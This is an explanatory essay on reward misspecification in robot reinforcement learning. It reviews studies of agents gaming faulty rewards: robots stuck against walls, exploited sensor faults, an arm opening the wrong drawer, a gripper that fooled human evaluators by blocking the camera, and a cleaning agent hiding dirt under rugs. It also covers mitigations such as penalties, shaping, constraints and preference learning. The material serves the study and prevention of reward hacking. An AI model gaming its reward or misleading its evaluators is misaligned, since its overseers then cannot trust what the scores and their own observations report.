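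Pan's group deliberately used rewards that gave the wrong weight to one of the things that mattered, replaced the right quantity with a related one, such as average speed instead of commuting time, or measured the right quantity in only part of the environment. The group then varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their neural networks, the precision with which they could choose actions, the amount of noise in their observations and the length of their training. The more capable agents often earned more of the specified reward and less of the true reward.

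For some rewards, agents beyond a certain level of capability abruptly switched to a different kind of behaviour, and the true reward fell sharply. This makes it risky to assume that a stronger learner will be safe because a weaker one behaved well. Pan's group therefore proposed detecting unusual policies directly and tested some simple detectors.

Of the abilities they varied, the set of available actions is the easiest to picture for a robot at the wall. A robot that can turn only in steps of 90° will either face the wall or leave it. If it can steer in steps of one degree, it can correct itself whenever it starts to slide off, and so spin its wheels against the wall for a whole run. Finer control would normally help a robot clean, but with the encoder reward it would also help the robot stay stuck.

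*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) comes closer to a robot with a faulty contact measurement than any of the four environments did. It adds sensor faults to simulated robots, including one modelled on failures of the motion sensors in real legged robots. When the total contact force passes 400 while the robot is moving forwards fast enough, the reward rises by ten times the force, so a single step past that threshold adds more than 4,000. For a simulated runner, the added fault is in an optical sensor, which gives a bonus when the front of the body dips too low at high speed. The experiments measured performance without these bonuses.

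In another test, a robotic arm had to reach a target, and one small region of space triggered extra reward, as if the arm were holding down a button. An arm was unlikely to find the region by chance, but a standard algorithm called TD3 found it consistently once the target in one of the runs lay inside it. As with the wet patch behind the chair legs, the fault did no harm until the robot's ordinary work took it there. The researchers wrote the faults in these tests into the reward, so the tests show what a learner does with such a fault but not how often real sensors have one.

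### A waist pressed against its limit

A simulated humanoid that walked with its waist joint turned to the limit is one of the closest recorded parallels to the robot at the wall. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained the humanoid in several stages. The original reward penalised waist movement, but Bora had taken that setting from a robot that turns with its hips, so Bora removed the penalty when training the humanoid to walk on rough terrain. The waist then stayed at its 45° limit for every step.

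This was not visible in the logs, where the robot with the stuck waist did better than the corrected version. Its average reward was 27.4, compared with 25.7, and it fell in 2.8% of cases, compared with 5.3%.

Bora explains that when a reward has no term for a joint, small side effects determine where the joint ends up. Suppose turning the waist helps the robot balance and so adds 0.1 to the reward per radian. Turning further always adds reward, so the waist turns until it reaches its mechanical limit. If the designer also deducts 0.2 times the square of the angle, the deduction grows faster the further the waist turns, and the best angle is 0.25 radians, or about 14°. Bora's own fix was to command a waist angle that was zero half the time and reward the robot for matching it.

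Whether the stuck waist was a failure is debatable. The humanoid fell less often with its waist stuck, so a designer who cared only about keeping it upright might accept the result. But it could not turn its torso, and on a real machine a motor would keep pushing against a stop.

The same humanoid also crept forwards when its command was to stand still. Its reward for matching the commanded speed was

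r = exp(−(v/0.5)²)

where v is the difference between the commanded and actual speed in metres per second. At 0.2 m/s, the robot still received 0.85 of the maximum, and at 0.05 m/s it received 0.99. The formula is almost flat near zero, so even a slight benefit from moving, such as easier balance, was enough to make creeping worthwhile. Bora added a deduction of 1.5 per metre per second while the command was zero. Creeping at 0.05 m/s then costs about 0.075 more, and in the trained robot the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

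A third problem could not be solved by changing the reward. Bora wanted the humanoid to lift one leg and gave it a sequence of poses to copy. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of the foot it stood on, so it would fall if it held the pose. The robot learned to keep both feet on the ground. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the amount of random exploration, but none made the robot lift its foot.

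The training program had nevertheless been making the task harder on schedule, as if the robot were succeeding, because the average error over all the joints was below the threshold of 0.25 radians. The hip that should have lifted the leg was wrong by 59°, or about 1.03 radians, but only for part of the motion. If one joint is wrong by that much for 30% of the time and nine others are perfect, the average error is 1.03 × 0.3 / 10, or about 0.03 radians. Bora recorded an average of 0.06 to 0.07 radians. Averaging concealed a large error in the joint that mattered, as it had with the encoder in the trial run.

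The first fix was to tilt the supporting leg by 20°, which brought the centre of mass to within 0.02 m of its foot. When Bora sent the corrected poses straight to the motors, without any learned policy, the raised foot stayed off the ground for the whole motion. Bora recommends judging progress by the largest error in the joints that are supposed to move, and counting a foot as lifted only when it carries less than 1 N.

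All of these results come from one series of policies on one simulated robot. They show in detail how each fault worked, but can't show how often other robots would develop the same faults.

### The right action on the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm the task of opening the middle drawer of a set whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from images of the arm's movements whether they carried out an instruction. The researchers judged success separately, by measuring in the simulator which drawers had moved and how far.

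Before this training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of trials. In another 14.1%, it failed and opened the upper drawer further. After the arm trained on Robometer's scores, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points. Both increased in each of five training runs. When the arm trained on the simulator's own measure of success instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

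Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training.

| Training reward | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the real arm, training with Robometer nearly tripled the wrong-drawer failures compared with training on the simulator's measure. The difference was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so it is fairly clear that failures increased, though not by how much.

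An engineer could easily miss this, because the success rate went up and Robometer appeared to be accurate. Given a random successful trial and a random failed one, it scores the successful one higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the arm achieves very little, which is easy to recognise. When the arm opened the wrong drawer in the failed trial, the figure drops to 54%, little better than chance.

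Robometer did not have to prefer the wrong drawer for training to encourage it. In the starting policy's trials, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all trials was 0.32. Luo and colleagues use a standard result for training that rewards high scores but also penalises moving away from the starting policy. Ideally, such training multiplies the probability of each outcome by

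e^(score/β)

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy back.

Suppose β is 0.5 and every trial of a given kind gets that kind's average score, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Successes then rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, and the remaining failures fall from 69% to 47%. Trials that open a drawer, right or wrong, become more common because both kinds score well above the fumbling they replace. The wall robot follows the same pattern early in training, when both driving and slipping replace idle time.

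This account also led to correct predictions. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube while another cube stood nearby. Luo and colleagues used the starting policy's scores to predict in which of three arrangements training would make the arm stack the wrong cube more often. Training raised the error rate from 20% to 69% of trials in the arrangement they picked and eliminated the error in the other two.

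Unlike the wall robot's encoder readings, the images contain the difference that matters, but it has little effect on the score. To fix this, the researchers returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position after each simulated trial, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those instead. An arm that has opened only the upper drawer then appears to have moved nothing. Training on these scores raised success in simulation by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. The method needs a simulator that can move the objects back, so it can't score trials on a real robot directly, though the table shows that its benefit carried over to real robots.

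### How common the failure is

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming from earlier lists and from other researchers' contributions. *AI Finds A Way* adds 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved. These collections show that the failure happens with many kinds of learner and task, but not how often it happens, because nobody counted the training runs without it.

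The selection could bias an estimate in either direction. People are more likely to remember and retell surprising cases than ones where a robot simply learned to walk. But a designer who quickly notices and corrects a faulty reward has little reason to publish the mistake, and *AI Finds A Way* says that most such stories circulate only informally. The collections are not independent either, since Krakovna, Lehman and Clune all worked on earlier ones before co-writing *AI Finds A Way*.

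Controlled experiments can measure how often a problem arises, but only under the conditions tested. Luo and colleagues found that 11 of 20 additional training runs made wrong-object failures more common. They had chosen tasks with a tempting wrong object in view, so the figure doesn't apply to robots in general.

Most of the evidence also comes from simulation. The Lego robot, the hobby car and the Khepera that drove in circles learned on real hardware, but the Franka arm only ran policies trained in a simulator. None of these robots learned to press against a wall with its wheels spinning.

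One reason may be that researchers who train real robots rarely let them stay stuck. The hobby car backed away after every collision, and the Khepera moved at random for five seconds between trials. These routines save researchers from freeing the robot by hand, and they also interrupt the behaviour that the faulty reward would reinforce. Training in simulation often avoids the fault by rewarding the robot's true speed.

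The wall case still lacks a direct test, although one would need little equipment. A researcher could train a small robot with its wheel-encoder count as the reward, once on a slippery floor and once on a rough one, while an overhead camera recorded its actual movement. If the argument is right, the count should keep rising on the slippery floor after the robot has stopped moving, and on the rough floor the robot should learn to turn away from the wall.

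## Writing a reward that accounts for contact and slipping

Mahadevan and Connell trained a box-pushing robot called OBELIX at IBM and described it in 1991. It had two signals that could be used in a reward to distinguish a stuck robot from a moving one. BUMP came on when an infrared detector sensed something right against the robot's front. STUCK came on when the drive motor's current rose above a fixed threshold, as it does when the robot pushes against something that will not move.

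### OBELIX

OBELIX was round, 12 inches across, and could drive forward or turn on the spot by 22° or 45° in either direction. Its task was to find cardboard boxes in a cluttered laboratory, push them until they jammed against a wall or another obstacle, and then free itself.

Mahadevan and Connell began with a single policy for the whole task. The robot received a reward of 1 if it drove forward with BUMP on in two successive steps and STUCK off in the second, and 0 otherwise. It was therefore rewarded for pushing a box across the floor, but not for pushing against a wall with the motor stalled.

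This worked poorly, so they divided the task into three behaviours and trained each on its own reward.

| Behaviour | In control | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting unstuck | While stalled and for five steps afterwards | +1 for being free and able to drive forward | −3 for remaining stalled |
| Pushing | While pushing a box and for five steps afterwards | +1 for driving forward in contact | −3 for losing contact |
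| Finding a box | At all other times | +3 if driving forward brings an object close to the front | −1 if it does not |

The reward for pushing didn't include STUCK. It didn't need to, because the behaviour for getting unstuck took control as soon as the motor stalled.

Mahadevan and Connell trained both versions with two learning algorithms and counted how many steps the robot spent pushing a box in a run of 2,000. The single policy pushed a box for 35 steps with one algorithm and 27 with the other, while the three behaviours did so for 72 and 65. Even the best result is under 4% of the run, partly because sonar is bad at detecting boxes. The results suggest that a robot can learn slowly even from a sensible reward. The single policy earned 0 both when the robot was stuck and when it wandered around an empty floor, so it had little to learn from until it happened to push a box. Both versions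 had the STUCK signal, so the comparison does not measure how much the signal helped.

OBELIX easily learned to turn when it was stuck, but not to turn in the right direction by the right amount. Random movements also freed it quickly.

STUCK detects a stalled motor but might miss a slipping wheel. The wall robot's motors push with 12 N when they stall, but its tyres slip on a wet floor at about 9 N. A current threshold equivalent to 10 N would detect the stall but miss the slip. OBELIX's original reward would then give 1 for every step at the wall, because the robot would be driving forward with BUMP on and STUCK off. A cleaning robot normally pushes against very little, so its designer could set the threshold at 5 N and detect both. OBELIX's threshold also had to be high enough that pushing a box didn't set it off.

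### Deducting reward for contact

Suppose the wall robot has a bumper, and its designer keeps the encoder reward but deducts a fixed amount for each second of contact. Pushing against the wall earns 0.3 m per second and driving back and forth earns 0.25 m per second on average, so a deduction of just over 0.05 m per second makes driving better. If the driving robot also touches the wall during its two-second turns, the deduction applies to it for a sixth of the time and has to exceed 0.06 m per second.

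These figures hold only for a room 3 m long. In a space 1 m long, driving earns about 0.19 m per second, so the deduction has to exceed 0.11 m per second. A deduction of 0.1 m per second that works in the larger room could therefore fail in a narrow hallway, and the robot could go back to pushing against the wall. A deduction of 0.3 m per second cancels the false distance, so a robot that turns without touching anything earns more than one that pushes, whatever the size of the room.

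The designer might prefer a single deduction the first time the robot touches a wall. In a ten-minute run, the deduction has to exceed 30 m, because pushing against the wall earns 180 m and driving earns 150 m. A deduction of 40 m would therefore work in that run but fail in any run longer than 800 s, because pushing earns 0.05 m more than driving every second. It would also fail if the driving robot touched a wall even once, since both robots would then lose the same 40 m.

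Deducting reward for every bump can make the problem worse. A robot with only a bumper has to touch the wall to detect it, so it bumps once per crossing, or 50 times in ten minutes. If each bump deducts 1 m, its total falls from 150 m to 100 m. The robot that stays at the wall bumps once and scores 179 m, so its lead grows from 30 m to 79 m. A larger penalty would widen the lead further. The designer could fix this by deducting reward for the duration of contact instead, or by adding a sensor that detects the wall before the robot reaches it.

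Large penalties can also discourage useful contact. If a robot cleaning along a skirting board earns 0.3 m per second but loses 0.5 m for touching it, it will leave the edges of the room dirty. *Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) tested the effect of greatly increasing the collision penalty for a simulated robot that had to press a button. With the larger penalty, a standard method for learning several different solutions produced policies that never touched the button and earned returns close to zero.

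Pressing the button was still worthwhile under the larger penalty. Braun and colleagues also tested a method that first searched for whole movements that worked, then trained policies from them. Its returns also fell, but all its policies pressed the button. The standard method failed because its early attempts mostly led to collisions, so it learned to avoid contact before learning how to use it.

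Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, discuss the same difficulty with cars that learn not to move. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the collision penalty gradually to its proper value as the driving improves. If the cleaning robot has a movement sensor, the designer could also deduct reward only when the robot is in contact and not moving, so that brushing along a skirting board isn't penalised.

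### Ending the run at contact

Another common fix is to end the run when something goes wrong. If the wall robot's run ends at contact, the robot earns at most 3 m by driving into the wall, but 150 m by turning just short of the wall and continuing. This works only if the robot can detect the wall before touching it. If it has only a bumper, driving straight ends every run within ten seconds, and circling is the better policy.

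Ending the run on contact deters crashing only if the rest of the run would add to the robot's total. Suppose the designer also wants to discourage idling and subtracts 0.3 m per second. If all runs last ten minutes, every total falls by 180 m and the ranking stays the same. If contact ends the run, the driving robot finishes with 150 − 180 = −30 m and the robot that goes straight into the wall finishes with 3 − 3 = 0 m, so crashing becomes the better policy. In general, adding a constant to every reward is sure to leave the best policies unchanged only if all possible runs from each state have the same length (Knox, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*).

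The designer can restore the ranking by deducting more than 30 m for ending the run early. In a one-hour run, the driving robot would finish at −180 m, so the deduction would have to exceed 180 m.

One reward function that Knox reproduces, for a car crossing a junction, deducts 0.01 for every step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. If a collision ends the run, a car that needs more than about 1,100 steps to cross would score higher by crashing immediately. Few crossings should take that long, but the reward avoids favouring a crash only because crossings are short.

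If every training run stops when the robot touches a wall, the robot also never practises getting away from one. It may need that practice in a home, where it will touch walls and nobody will end the run.

### Rewarding movement or newly cleaned floor

The designer could stop correcting the encoder and reward something closer to the task, such as true displacement or the area of floor the brush has covered for the first time. The table compares the three rewards over ten minutes. It assumes a 3 m by 3 m room, a brush 0.2 m wide, a slippery floor and a robot that can turn without touching the wall. The robot that cleans in rows turns at the end of each row, moves over one brush width and comes back.

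| Behaviour | Encoder distance | True displacement | Newly covered floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing against the wall | 180 m | 3 m | 0.6 m² |
| Driving back and forth in one lane | 150 m | 150 m | 0.6 m² |
| Circling | 167 m | 167 m | 1.6 m² |
| Cleaning in rows | 152 m | 152 m | 9 m² |

Rewarding true displacement removes the advantage of being stuck against the wall, but circling still earns more than cleaning in rows. Rewarding newly covered floor makes cleaning in rows earn the most, by a wide margin. A second pass over the same floor earns nothing, so the robot gains no reward by repeating the circle or the single lane.

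The area reward also has loopholes. Floor counts as covered when the brush passes over it, even if the dirt stays behind, so the robot has no reason to slow down for a sticky patch. If the designer discounts later rewards, it has a reason to hurry. The robot also covers the whole room in a little over three minutes and earns nothing for the rest of the run, so it could spend the remaining time against the wall without lowering its score, even if somebody dropped crumbs behind it. The designer could make each square count again after an hour, or could reward the robot for the dirt it collects, but rewarding dirt collected would reintroduce the problem of the vacuum cleaner that supplies its own dirt to collect.

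Both repairs also need a measurement of the robot's position that does not come from its wheel encoders.

### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning can lead a robot to pursue those rewards instead of the task. In an example from Brown University lecture slides (2024), a robot footballer is rewarded for getting the ball as well as for scoring, and the rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

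Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that can't do this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over n steps, with each step discounted as usual, these additions come to

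[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In an endless run, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the robot started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In a run of fixed length, the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end, or the robot can gain by finishing where the potential is high.

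The robot can't make a net gain from such a reward by looping back to its starting state. The circling bicycle needed a reward of this form, and Ng and colleagues trace several well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack it. OBELIX's reward for getting free lacks it too. If a single policy controlled the whole robot, it could get stuck repeatedly to collect +1 for each escape. A potential-based version would deduct as much for getting stuck as it gave for getting free.

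The same guarantee holds when the best policy under the original reward is a bad one. Suppose the designer of the wall robot keeps the encoder reward and tries to discourage contact by giving every position at the wall a potential of −20 and every other position 0. With γ at 0.99, the step that takes the robot to the wall adds 0.99 × (−20) − 0 = −19.8. Each further step at the wall then adds 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = +0.2. Discounted to the moment of contact, these additions sum to 0.2 × 0.99/0.01 = 19.8. They exactly cancel the initial penalty, so pushing against the wall is still the best policy.

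Shaping is useful when the reward is right but the robot has not found how to earn it, as when a robot rewarded for true displacement stays at a wall. The designer can add a potential that rises by 0.1 m for every 9° the robot turns away from the wall. Each command to turn away then earns a small reward immediately, and turning back loses it. A poorly chosen potential can still slow learning, according to Brown University, though it does not change which policy is best.

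Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of addition, apart from rescaling the whole reward, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. With the encoder reward, the designer wants a contact penalty to change the best policy. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward and the shaping reward as separate functions and reporting the return from each. The contact penalty then belongs in the true reward, where somebody has to justify it, and the bonus for turning belongs in the shaping reward.

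Practice often falls short of this. Of 19 publications on learning to drive that Knox and colleagues reviewed, at least 13 included some shaping, such as rewards for staying in the centre of the lane. None of the eight they examined closely explicitly separated the two kinds of reward. Knox adds that designers often overlook the assumptions behind the guarantee, such as that the algorithm stores a separate value for every state. Most modern robots learn with neural networks, which don't store values this way.

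### Constraints instead of weights

A contact penalty has the drawback that somebody must choose its size. A constraint replaces that choice with a limit, for example that the robot may spend at most 5% of its time in contact with the wall. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limit. It usually does this by deducting a penalty for contact and adjusting the penalty's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training. It raises the weight while the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it while the robot is within the limit.

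For a wall robot that can only push or drive back and forth, the multiplier settles at 0.05 m per second, where pushing and driving earn the same reward. In the 1 m space it settles at 0.11 m per second. The algorithm finds these values, which the designer would otherwise have to calculate for each room.

The encoder reward is still wrong, so the robot slips for the full 5% of the time that the limit allows and drives or turns for the other 95%. A limit of zero would prevent this slipping, but it would also rule out the contact needed to clean along a wall.

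*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) removed the reward altogether and described a task only by constraints. The robot, Sony's Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs, four with driven wheels, and had to stand up from arbitrary positions. Success meant meeting five constraints: the legs had to end within 0.001 radians or metres of their target positions, and the robot had to finish level without falling over, swinging its legs too fast or touching the floor with its body.

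They compared this approach with five hand-designed rewards in simulation. To keep the comparison fair, they used only the constraints on the final position and on falling. The robot stood up with the constraints but did not reach the target pose with any of the five rewards. They do not rule out that another reward could have worked. A policy trained in simulation with all five constraints then stood the real robot up from all 19 starting positions they tried.

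The limits held only approximately. The constraint on body contact allowed no contact, but in simulation the body still touched the floor 0.6% of the time with all five constraints in force. The figure was 0.5% with only the constraints on position and falling, fell to 0.1% when the contact constraint was added, and rose to 1.0% when the limit on leg speed was added too. Each figure is an average of ten runs, so some of the variation may be chance. Such a constraint is not enough on its own where any contact is dangerous.

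Ishihara and colleagues also point out that some tasks, such as walking as fast as possible, need maximisation. Cleaning could be written as a quantity to maximise ("collect as much dirt as possible") or as a limit to meet ("leave no square dirty for more than a day"). The limit gives the robot no reason to keep raising its dirt count once the floor is clean. It still requires a sensor that detects dirt, just as a limit on contact requires one that detects the wall.

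### A cleaning robot that covers dirt with rugs

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) applies a similar penalty to a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moves on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty and one containing a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, including those covered by a rug. The true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

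Osei first wrote two simple programs and ran them on 20 random layouts. One covered every dirty square it stood on, and it reached the maximum sensor reading of 24 each time but delivered nothing. The other did the task as intended, averaging 23.9 on the sensor and delivering 3.6 of the four units. The sensor therefore hardly distinguished the two programs, and covering the squares takes less work.

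A neural network trained for 500 runs with the sensor reading as its reward covered two squares and delivered nothing. Osei then trained another for 800 runs, deducting 2 from the reward for every covered square and 2 for any dirt still on board at the end of a run. Covering a square now raised the sensor count by 1 but lost 2, so leaving the dirt alone was better. The second network covered no squares and delivered two units.

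The cost fits the fault exactly in this small world. Every unit of dirt that stops showing on the sensor has been delivered, covered or carried around until the end, so

sensor gain = dirt delivered + cost

If a designer could guarantee that the cost never exceeded some number K, the robot would deliver at least the sensor gain minus K in every run. Osei derived this lower bound but did not train a robot under such a cap.

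The same accounting works for the wall robot. Its encoder distance equals its true distance plus the distance its wheels slipped, or 180 = 3 + 177 over ten minutes. Subtracting the slip would repair the reward, but a sensor that measured slip would also give the true distance, which the designer could have rewarded directly. Osei's penalty is easier to compute because covering, unlike slipping, is an action the robot chooses, so the program can count it without looking at the floor.

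The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the cost. The second network also trained for 300 more runs, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstration runs in which a program delivered the dirt as intended. The first network had no demonstrations. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the first network even though the cost still applied. This suggests the demonstrations mattered a good deal. Training one network with demonstrations but no cost, and another with the cost but no demonstrations, would have separated the two effects.

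Osei also used a single layout for all training and testing, and compared the networks on one final run each. Some of the figures for those runs are inconsistent. The grid starts with a sensor reading of 20, so the first network's reported gain of 2 should have brought it to 22, but Osei gives 23. Osei also describes the second network as free of abandoned dirt. It had a cost of 1 and had covered nothing, so by the identity it must have ended the run with one unit still on board.

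The formula may even encourage this. Picking up dirt raises the sensor count by 1 immediately, while the deduction of 2 comes only at the last step. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a deduction of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for slightly less than 1, so picking up dirt early and never delivering it can earn more than leaving it, though delivering it earns even more. Osei attributes the unfinished work to inefficient navigation, since the robot tended to move back and forth near the edges of the grid, and the results don't rule that out.

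### Checks before training

Designers usually discover faults like these by training a robot and watching it. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight groups that replied had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the car behaved acceptably. Knox also surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had done the same for their most recent reward. A reward tuned this way may suit only one algorithm, one training time and one environment. The wall robot's deduction of 0.1 m per second, for example, works in the room where the designer tuned it but fails in the hallway.

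Some faults in a reward can be found without any training. Knox and colleagues recommend taking two runs that any reasonable person would rank the same way and calculating the return of each. They compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine published rewards they could check gave the crash a higher return. In a simplified version from Knox, a car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, for a return of 3, while the parked car gets 0.

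The other two rewards failed a finer test, which measures how often a car can crash and still score as well as a parked one. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash loses 50 and staying parked earns 0. A car that succeeds five times for every crash then averages 0, the same as a parked car. If each trip is 1 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 5.5 km. Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for all nine rewards and compared it with accident figures for American drivers. Even under the most cautious reward, a car could score as well as a parked one while crashing about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

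For the cleaning robot, the designer can use the four behaviours in the table of rewards above. Most people would rank cleaning in rows first, then circling, then the single lane, and pushing against the wall last. The encoder reward gets four of the six pairs the wrong way round, including all three that involve pushing against the wall. True displacement gets only one pair wrong, ranking circling above cleaning in rows. Deducting 0.1 m per second of contact from the encoder reward leaves the same single error. Newly covered floor gets no pairs wrong, though it gives the single lane and pushing against the wall the same score.

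Comparing a stuck run with a good one is the same kind of check, but it happens after a robot has failed. Before training, the designer has to imagine the bad runs. Knox and colleagues list other questions that help, such as whether the reward leaves out an outcome somebody cares about or counts the same outcome twice. Those questions might still not lead the designer to consider a wet floor.

The designer also has to get the physics of the imagined run right. A designer who assumes the wheels will stall would conclude that the encoder reward is safe. Staging the run is more reliable. The designer can drive the robot into a wall, keep the motors on for a minute and record every sensor, then repeat this on tile, carpet and a wet floor, and with the wheels off the ground. If the reward calculated from any of these recordings exceeds the reward for a minute of cleaning, the robot is likely to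 learn that behaviour in training.

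## Learning the reward from people and data

A designer who checks a reward before training has to anticipate the wet floor, but someone watching the robot at the wall can see that it isn't cleaning. Several methods therefore get part of the reward from people or data. These methods can detect the slipping wheels only if some sign of the slip reaches the person or program that judges the robot.

### The written reward as evidence

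*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the settings the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer expects only grass and dirt paths, so the reward has no meaningful value for lava, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through lava. A reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour in every setting the designer considered, so the missing penalty is not evidence that lava is safe.

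The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the settings they consider:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

Here V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward would produce in those settings. The constant β measures how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the wall robot has a bumper, and its designer could have written either of two rewards. The plain reward counts encoder distance, and the contact reward also deducts 0.3 m for every second of contact. The designer wrote the plain one after considering only open floor. Both rewards produce the same driving there, so if the robot began with even odds on which reward the designer wants, seeing the plain one leaves those odds unchanged.

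The result changes if the program wrongly assumes that the designer had considered a slippery wall. The plain reward would produce pushing, which is worth 180 m to a designer who cares only about encoder distance and 3 m to one who objects to contact. The contact reward would produce driving, which is worth 150 m to both if the robot turns without touching the wall. With β at 0.02 per metre, the first designer would write the plain reward 65% of the time and the second 5%. Given the plain reward, the robot would assign a 93% probability that contact doesn't matter. The method therefore needs an accurate record of what the designer considered.

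Uncertainty about the reward only helps if the robot acts cautiously on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample rewards that the designer might have meant, and the robot picks the path with the best worst-case result across them. If the two rewards above are equally likely, the worst case is 3 m for pushing and 150 m for driving, so the robot drives.

The experiments used a simulated grid and counted the runs in which the robot crossed lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, and the terrain only affected the pattern of 50 sensor readings. The robot still avoided lava if the reward was a weighted sum of those readings. It did much worse if the reward came from a classifier whose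 only labels were "dirt", "grass" and "target", partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The harder version is closer to the wall case, since a designer who has not thought of slipping will not have built a slip detector. A motor-current sensor might be enough, because the robot never encountered fast wheels and a high current together on open floor. With only encoders, no candidate reward can distinguish slipping from driving, so even a very cautious robot may push against the wall.

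In another test, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but conflicting readings of lava, which registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified. A cleaning robot with an encoder and a laser scanner could similarly favour places where both measure movement.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that caution also keeps a robot away from unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. For a cleaning robot, these would include the dusty strip along the skirting board. They suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. The designer could then say that the robot may touch a wall but not stay there.

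### Rewards from human comparisons

People can also judge the behaviour itself. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents by having people compare pairs of short clips and pick the one closer to the goal. The program finds the reward function that best explains the choices so far, trains the agent on it, and then selects new pairs whose ranking is still uncertain. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

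OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned a backflip from about 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, and the backflip it produced was less elegant.

Many of these methods use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

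1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A))

where R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two clips. If people choose driving over pushing 95% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by about 2.9 in favour of driving. Nobody has to foresee the wall for this to work. The clips come from the robot's current behaviour, so once it starts to slip there often, somebody will probably see it and choose the other clip.

The learned reward's inputs must still include what the person saw. If they include only encoder readings, the predicted preference between straight driving and slipping stays at 50% after any number of comparisons. In longer clips, a robot that drives back and forth has to turn, while a robot pushing against the wall does not. The program might therefore wrongly learn that people like turning, and the robot could then spin on the spot.

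Evaluators can also miss a failure when their view of the scene is limited. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators could not easily judge depth from the image, and their approval reinforced the behaviour. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, without changing the learning method.

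An overhead camera would show evaluators that the wall robot is stationary, but a camera on the robot's front might show only a blank wall. Krakovna and colleagues add that a learned reward can be wrong because it generalises poorly to behaviour that nobody has judged. Further feedback can correct the resulting exploits, provided people keep watching after the robot appears to have learned the task.

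A vision-language model, which processes images and text, can make the comparisons instead. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on such a model's preferences, without a separate reward function, whose errors would carry over into the policy. This saves human labour, but the policy still learns the model's mistakes about what the images show.

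### Constraints from demonstrations

Anwar and colleagues keep a simple written reward and use demonstrations to infer what the robot must avoid. In their example, a lion is on the shorter of two bridges, but the simulator doesn't include it, so an agent trained there takes the short bridge. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer bridge, although it earns less reward, and the learner infers that something must be wrong with the short one.

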